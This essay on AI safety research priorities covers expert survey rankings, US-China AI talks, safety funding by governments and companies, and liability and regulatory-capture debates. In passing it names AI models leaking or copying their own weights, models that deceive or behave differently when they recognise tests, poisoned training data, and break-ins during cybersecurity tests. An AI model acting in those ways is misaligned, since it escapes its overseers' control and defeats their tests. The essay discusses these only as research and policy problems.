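In the first three areas, opinions were more polarised than if they had been spread evenly. An average can then be misleading. If half the experts rate an area 1 and half rate it 5, the average is 3, which nobody chose. A funder would learn more by asking each camp for its reasons than from the average.

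The first two areas include the guaranteed-safety research and the efforts to reverse-engineer models described earlier. Interpretability experts agreed much more about checking and applying interpretability methods, which came thirteenth with an average variance of 0.44.

The five areas with the strongest agreement all ranked in the top 15, partly because an average close to 5 leaves little room for disagreement.

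### Important, cheap or possible?

O'Brien and colleagues list nine areas that experts considered important but much less tractable with $10 million over two years:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening access controls and the interfaces to a model's weights | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 | 3.50 |
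| Stopping models from leaking or copying their own weights | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing, which includes secure enclaves | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Using weaker AI systems to help train and supervise stronger ones | 4.00 | 3.22 |

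Most of these are security engineering. Access control came joint third for importance, joint 71st for tractability and 44th for promise. A rating of 3 is neutral, so the experts were mostly unsure that $10 million would achieve much. That is reasonable, since the work may require new hardware. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme alone has a budget several times larger than $10 million.

The security company Irregular, RAND and other organisations found a similar pattern when they consulted more than 20 experts from AI companies, industry, government and universities for *AI Security Priorities: A Field-Wide Agenda*. According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. They need partnerships between companies and governments, or deep technical research such as making confidential computing widely usable.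 The most cost-effective priorities are more basic, such as shared resources, assessment methods and incident response procedures.

The order can therefore change even if everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a common format for incident reports would cost £1 million and prevent £5 million of losses, while more secure chips would cost £100 million and prevent £200 million. The chips would prevent more losses in total, but the report format would prevent more per pound spent (£5 against £2). A funder with £10 million could pay only for the report format, while a government that can afford both should fund both.

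The promise score does not fully match any of these criteria. It multiplies how strongly experts agree that an area is important by how strongly they agree that it is tractable. An area rated 4 on both scores 16, while one rated 5 for importance and 3 for tractability scores 15, but the experts' answers don't show that the first is a better use of money. Funders with long horizons or large budgets should give more weight to importance and reassess what their own money could achieve.

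### What can rivals afford to share?

Safety research is an area of mutual interest if each country gains more from sharing it, through harm prevented at home, than it loses by helping its rivals. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that an accident with country B's AI will cost country A £10 billion, and A has a method that would halve that chance. Sharing the method is worth £200 million to A. If it also helps B's companies take £50 million of business from A's, A still gains. If the method makes B's AI much more capable, A may lose more than it gains.

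In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. Rivals have also cooperated to reduce uncertainty, as with the Open Skies Treaty on unarmed surveillance flights, and to share costs, as with the International Space Station.

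Bucknall and colleagues weigh four risks of sharing AI safety research:

- It may make AI more capable everywhere, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did.
- It may help a rival catch up.
- It may reveal secrets. For example, people who design tests for knowledge about biological weapons may have to discuss sensitive information.
- It may give a rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries use.

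They compared four areas of research and concluded that two may be particularly suitable for cooperation. The first is verifying claims about AI systems and how developers use them, possibly with hardware-enabled mechanisms. The second is developing shared protocols. A testing protocol could specify how many times to run each test and what to record, while each country kept its own test questions secret. Some details would still be sensitive, because advice on how to bring out a model's hidden abilities could also help a rival use them.

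Bucknall and colleagues assessed the risks of cooperating in each area but not the specific benefits, so an area can be safe to share without being a high priority. Testing for weapons-related abilities, which ranked second in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, is their main example of research that could leak secrets. Verification and monitoring built into hardware is closer to what Bucknall and colleagues recommend sharing, but it ranked 49th in the survey and was among the ten most disputed areas. It may have ranked low partly because verification is most valuable if countries want an agreement they can check, and O'Brien and colleagues did not ask about that.

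A country might therefore fund weapons tests alone or with close allies, and work with rivals on verification. Scientists already cooperate to some extent. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-authors.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two governments have worked together much less than their scientists have. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Unofficial talks have lasted longer. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), which features a participant in seven years of these talks, describes shared concern about cyberattacks and biological threats involving AI.

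At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials thought the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. If either country expects the other to use the talks this way, it has a reason to say less to avoid revealing secrets.

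In its talks with China, the US wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft. The first dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

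After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, but they used different terms for the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, called it "artificial intelligence" throughout its announcement (*Urgent*, 2026).

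The governments also need to agree on what counts as an incident. Suppose an AI agent in one country tricks invoice agents at 50 companies in the other country into paying a false supplier. This could be a crime, a malfunction or an attack by a state, and the victims may not know which for weeks. If officials report every case like this, they may overlook the serious ones, but if they wait until they are sure, the warning may come too late. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify. By mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

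The agenda expanded in November to include testing methods. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Procedures for testing models and reporting incidents resemble the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable for cooperation, because countries can discuss them without revealing how their best models work.

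When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he did not mention any exchange of testing methods. He also argued that keeping American companies ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That week, the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese organisations rent abroad.

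Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. The promise about military decisions is coordination. It needs the kind of verification research that Bucknall and colleagues recommend, because neither country can easily check whether a person in the other made a decision or only approved a machine's choice. A working alert channel or a joint test of a model would be collaboration. So far, the two governments have agreed more about which dangers to discuss than about what research to do together.

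### Present harm or future harm?

Experts also disagree about which harms research should address first. The survey's ranking excludes all 20 areas on fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability because too few respondents rated them. This reflects who responded and which fields they chose, so it isn't evidence that experts consider these areas unimportant. The ranking also excludes tests of how well AI can automate AI research for the same reason, although any agreement on the pace of development would need such tests.

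A larger study assessed present and future harms together. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked experts to assess 24 risks for 2025 to 2030 over several rounds (Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*). The five with the highest expected severity were dangerous AI capabilities, competitive pressure, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Even if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts gave five of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. These included environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent), alongside dangerous capabilities and weapons (12 per cent each).

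These results depend partly on the definition of catastrophe, which covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale. US agencies value a life at $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold, so a risk can qualify much more easily through economic losses than through deaths.

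The probabilities are also hard to take literally. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 if no extra efforts are made. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. Many of the risks overlap, so the real combined figure would be lower. Even so, the study is better evidence that experts worry about both kinds of harm than of how likely each one is.

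Some research helps with both present harms and possible future ones. A better way to recognise when a model behaves differently in tests could reveal flattery that harms users today and hidden abilities that matter later. Other choices involve a trade-off, and more data would not settle how to weigh a harm that is certain now against a much larger one that may never happen.

### Prevention or resilience?

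The survey cannot show how to divide money between preventing incidents and limiting their damage, because O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on research into models and their immediate surroundings. The Irregular and RAND agenda also covers institutions, and its authors rank incident response among the most cost-effective priorities.

Preventing incidents and reducing the damage from each one partly substitute for each other. Suppose AI fraud causes 100 incidents a year at £1 million each. Halving either the number of incidents or the cost of each one saves £50 million. Halving both saves £75 million, so the second measure adds only £25 million. A funder should therefore check what others are already paying for. But for harm that nobody can repair, such as mass deaths from a new pathogen, prevention and early detection matter much more than recovery.

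### Theory or practical tests?

The experts surveyed most clearly supported practical evaluation, but the question they were asked favoured this kind of research because a new test can be ready within two years, while a theory of how models learn may take much longer. Theoretical foundations for evaluation still did well, ranking 24th with a promise score of 15.50 from at least 15 raters. This suggests that experts value theory more when they can see how it would improve tests.

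Practical tests have their own limits. O'Brien and colleagues note that nine of their top 15 areas emphasise evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm instead of dealing with its causes. Finding deception in a model, for example, doesn't make the model honest. One respondent worried that detecting abilities researchers already suspect may be feasible, but that finding unexpected ones is much harder. Another warned that research on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, could also help developers create them. That would be a reason against including it in any agreement between rivals.

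## Have money and practice followed the agendas?

Research agendas matter only if someone funds the work and companies use the results. Estimates of the effort's size depend heavily on what counts as safety research, and the companies that spend the most on AI disclose little about how they divide the money.

### Counting papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The share of papers classed as AI safety rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes one conference that had not yet taken place.

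This definition of safety excludes much of the work on reliability. A study of why an agent books the same invoice differently on different days would probably fall into the second class. Much of what the definition does include has little to do with watching or stopping a system in use:

| What counts | Papers | Share of all papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI safety | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Interpretability | 657 | 1.2% |
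| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and tests for dangerous capabilities | 341 | 0.6% |
| Monitoring and control | 62 | 0.1% |

The bottom row understates the work on monitoring because the count excludes company reports and preprints, where much of it appears. Even so, academic researchers seem to have taken little interest in monitoring, which ranked fourth in the expert survey by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues.

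Safety's measured share of AI research depends heavily on how safety is defined. An older count by Georgetown University put it at 2 per cent between 2017 and 2022, several times the conference figure for 2019. Its definition was wider and included ethics, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), and the count covered AI publications in general, not just three conferences. For American authors alone, the share was 5 per cent, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

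Dedicated safety funders account for little of the recent growth in safety papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the conferences had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the analysts' list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or about 16 per cent. The list misses some links, but most of the new authors evidently work without support from safety charities. Among philanthropic funders, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy and only ten credit the next largest. These paper counts don't show how much each funder spent.

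### What companies spend

Companies' safety efforts are harder to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that industry produces over 90 per cent of notable AI models, and that developers of the most capable ones increasingly withhold even the size of their training data. Outsiders have no comparable figures for safety staff or budgets. The 5 per cent of computing power in Gan's model, for example, was an assumption about a hypothetical company.

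Some analysts therefore count what companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers based on their titles. Up to the end of 2025, the share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

Safety's share of a company's publications can fall while its safety research grows. If a company publishes ten safety posts and ten others one year, then 15 and 35 the next, safety's share drops from 50 to 30 per cent even though the number of safety posts rises by half. According to the analysis, Anthropic's product teams may simply have started publishing more. The analysis also includes a warning that the three companies' shares are not comparable, because a blog post on a company's front page and a paper in an index are different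 units.

### Britain's Alignment Project

Governments publish more about their spending. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million to fund research on making AI act as people intend. Governments, charities and companies have since raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its report *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

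The UK AI Security Institute judged whether each proposal to the Alignment Project was relevant, feasible, original and likely to be useful, and whether the team could deliver it. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder may also score applications by its own criteria. AI companies among the funders can therefore have some say in which outside research goes ahead.

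The grants mostly fund theoretical work. One supports Scientist AI, the cautious judge described earlier, at Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board, but expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the proposals. Another grant pays economists, including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, to study rules and incentives for AI systems, such as what a system should remember or forget. A third supports a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make the resulting models easier to predict.

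These projects are too recent to judge. The programme's future is also unclear. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A shortage of interested researchers is probably not the reason, since fewer than one in thirteen applications succeeded in the first round.

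### The American programmes

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. According to the plan, as quoted in Breaking Defense, developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

In June 2026, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge, which will fund university teams and give them access to leading companies' models and computing power. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges, including several that a company using an AI agent to handle invoices would recognize. One is to develop tests that credibly predict how an agent will perform in use. Another is to find the cause of a failure that emerges only after many steps, when investigators can't see inside the model.

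DARPA, which wants the results for military use, also makes the public-good argument that private industry underfunds these problems because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. The grants are $750,000 to $3 million each, according to *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026). Joe O'Brien, who led the expert survey, welcomed the Action Plan's research item in comments published by his think tank, IAPS, but wanted it to cover topics that industry neglects, such as interactions between agents.

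Money for the government's own testing has been much tighter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests models, and Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026. A budget request for 2027 would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, partly to promote American AI abroad (NIST, 2026). In June, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

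The government has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre has no permanent leader, has been asked to report informally to the White House and has stopped publishing its research. Outsiders, such as a company choosing an invoice agent, therefore can't use its test results. Some people think the centre's closeness to the White House could bring it more money, while critics fear that it will alter or mute findings to suit the industry.

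The White House asked Congress to cut funding for the group of science agencies that includes the National Science Foundation by 31.3 per cent in 2027 (James, 2026, *Overview of FY2027 CJS Appropriations*). In July, the government also pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is about 500 times CAISI's annual budget, but it is mainly for using AI rather than making AI more reliable.

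### Europe, Singapore and China

Comparable totals for other governments are scarce because many fund this research through broader programmes. Singapore put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and later made it the country's AI safety institute. In 2025, the European Commission's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. In China, much of the work takes place at state-backed institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also build capable models, so their total budgets would not show how much goes to safety.

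### A small share of a very large total

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that AI investment in 2026 is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy, which implies more than $500 billion. The Alignment Project, ARIA's programme, and the annual budgets of CAISI and its British counterpart total roughly $200 million. The British budget is about eight times CAISI's. The total counts some money twice and treats several years of grants as one year's, but it is still less than 0.05% of the year's investment in AI.

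Comparing the $500 billion with the $200 million exaggerates the imbalance, because most of the $500 billion pays for chips and data centres, and the $200 million leaves out everything companies spend on safety. Checking whether anyone has met the proposal to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety would require a breakdown of those budgets. Still, if safety research is keeping pace with investment, companies must be paying for nearly all of it, and outsiders can't check whether they are.

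### Influence or coincidence?

These programmes overlap heavily with the *Singapore Consensus*, but their organisers mostly cite other sources. DARPA cites the Action Plan, conversations with the people who wrote it, and a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants who want more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit laboratory Redwood Research.

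The overlap would exist even if no funder had read the *Singapore Consensus*. Its first edition drew on agendas by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it and the Alignment Project share some sources. The timing also suggests that the *Singapore Consensus* did not have a large influence. The share of safety papers rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, before the first Singapore conference. Britain announced grants for societal resilience at the Seoul summit in May 2024, two years before the *Singapore Consensus* made resilience a separate area. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes the 20 projects that won grants of up to £200,000 each.

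Governments also keep commissioning their own lists of priorities. In April 2026, a month before the second Singapore conference, American experts met at the National Science Foundation's request to identify priorities for securing AI systems, according to the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026).

The agenda can still influence funders through people, since members of the Singapore committee also advise them. One could check for this influence by looking at topics that are rare elsewhere. If several funders began programmes on AI metrology after the 2025 edition, or dropped corrigibility after the 2026 edition left it out, the match would be less likely to be a coincidence.

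### Methods that companies already have

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which complicates the case for more research. For example, existing methods could have prevented this year's break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, because isolating a test computer requires no new science.

Suppose 100 incidents would happen each year if nobody took precautions. Known methods would prevent 60 of them if every company used them, but only half of companies do, so they prevent 30. The number prevented is

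100 × *a* × *m*

where *a* is the share of companies that use the methods and *m* is the share of incidents that the methods can prevent. Research that raises *m* from 0.6 to 0.8 prevents ten more incidents. Persuading companies to raise *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 prevents 24 more. Once *a* is 0.9, the same research prevents 18 more instead of ten. Wider use therefore makes new research more valuable, and the best case for funding research includes a plan to get the results used.

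This simple model treats adoption and research as separate, but research can also make methods cheap enough for more companies to use, as probes did for monitoring and AI did for software proofs. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also do not say how many incidents they mean by "many", and precautions look more obvious after an accident. Companies have no adequate method to adopt for some problems, such as handling models that recognise tests or building safeguards that survive the release of a model's weights. The finding weakens the case for research on problems with known solutions, but not on these harder ones.

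### What would make companies use them?

A large buyer can insist on better systems. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US government to favour interpretable AI when it buys systems for high-stakes work. This could quickly create a market for interpretable AI, but a buyer has to be able to check that it got what it asked for, and there is no agreed test of whether a model is interpretable. Requirements for complete logs, a working off switch or a trial on the buyer's own invoices would be easier to enforce.

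Insurers could reward the same precautions with lower premiums. If an invoice agent's expected losses are £100,000 a year, and a payment delay cuts them to £40,000, an insurer could lower the premium by up to £60,000. The company would have a reason to pay for the delay even if it had ignored the risk before. Insurers need records of past losses to set such discounts, so this works better for misdirected payments than for disasters that have never happened.

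Liability makes developers pay for harm to other people. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, prefers liability to having officials approve models. From 9 December 2026, EU rules will apply strict liability, under which an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

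Suppose a £2 million test would find a fault that has a 30 per cent chance of costing customers £10 million. The expected harm is £3 million, so a developer liable for all of it would run the test. If only half the victims could prove what caused their losses, the developer would expect to pay £1.5 million and would save money by skipping the test. Good logs would help victims prove their cases, which gives developers a reason not to keep them. Liability therefore works best alongside a legal duty to keep records. Liability also deters a developer much less when the possible damage exceeds everything the developer owns.

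American lawmakers have not agreed on such duties. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would set national rules and temporarily override state ones. Congress had stalled by September, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). That month, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact but did not explain how the government would monitor it.

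### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stronger rules but opposes a general pause. He called for slower development in September 2026, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading developers, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

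The plan would create steady demand for testing. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be long enough for the most basic audit that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues describe, but probably not for the deeper ones. The plan also depends on measurements that are still unreliable, such as whether one model is "much stronger" than another and whether an unfinished training run is risky.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, for example by imposing costs that large companies can afford and new rivals can't. In October, he had already objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech,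 Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

He has a good point about the threshold. Stanford HAI finds that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued for three years, a fixed threshold set at today's frontier would end up about 36 times below the frontier (3.3³ ≈ 36). Lawmakers could fix this by raising the threshold as the frontier moves, which would leave the duties on the largest developers unchanged.

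The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Compulsory paperwork costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. A waiting period and a power to block training would mainly restrict companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. But if every leading company had to wait, they might all keep their places without fear of being overtaken by a rival.

Critics who want more regulation share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and questions whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI do not design. Sacks has a similar worry but draws the opposite conclusion. In September, he told CBS News that safety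 was up to the developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

A government can reduce the risk of capture by having its own experts check what companies tell it. The American centre best placed to do this has about $10 million a year and no permanent leader. If Congress passed Amodei's plan without changing that, officials would have to decide whether to block a training run based largely on evidence from the company that wanted to start it.
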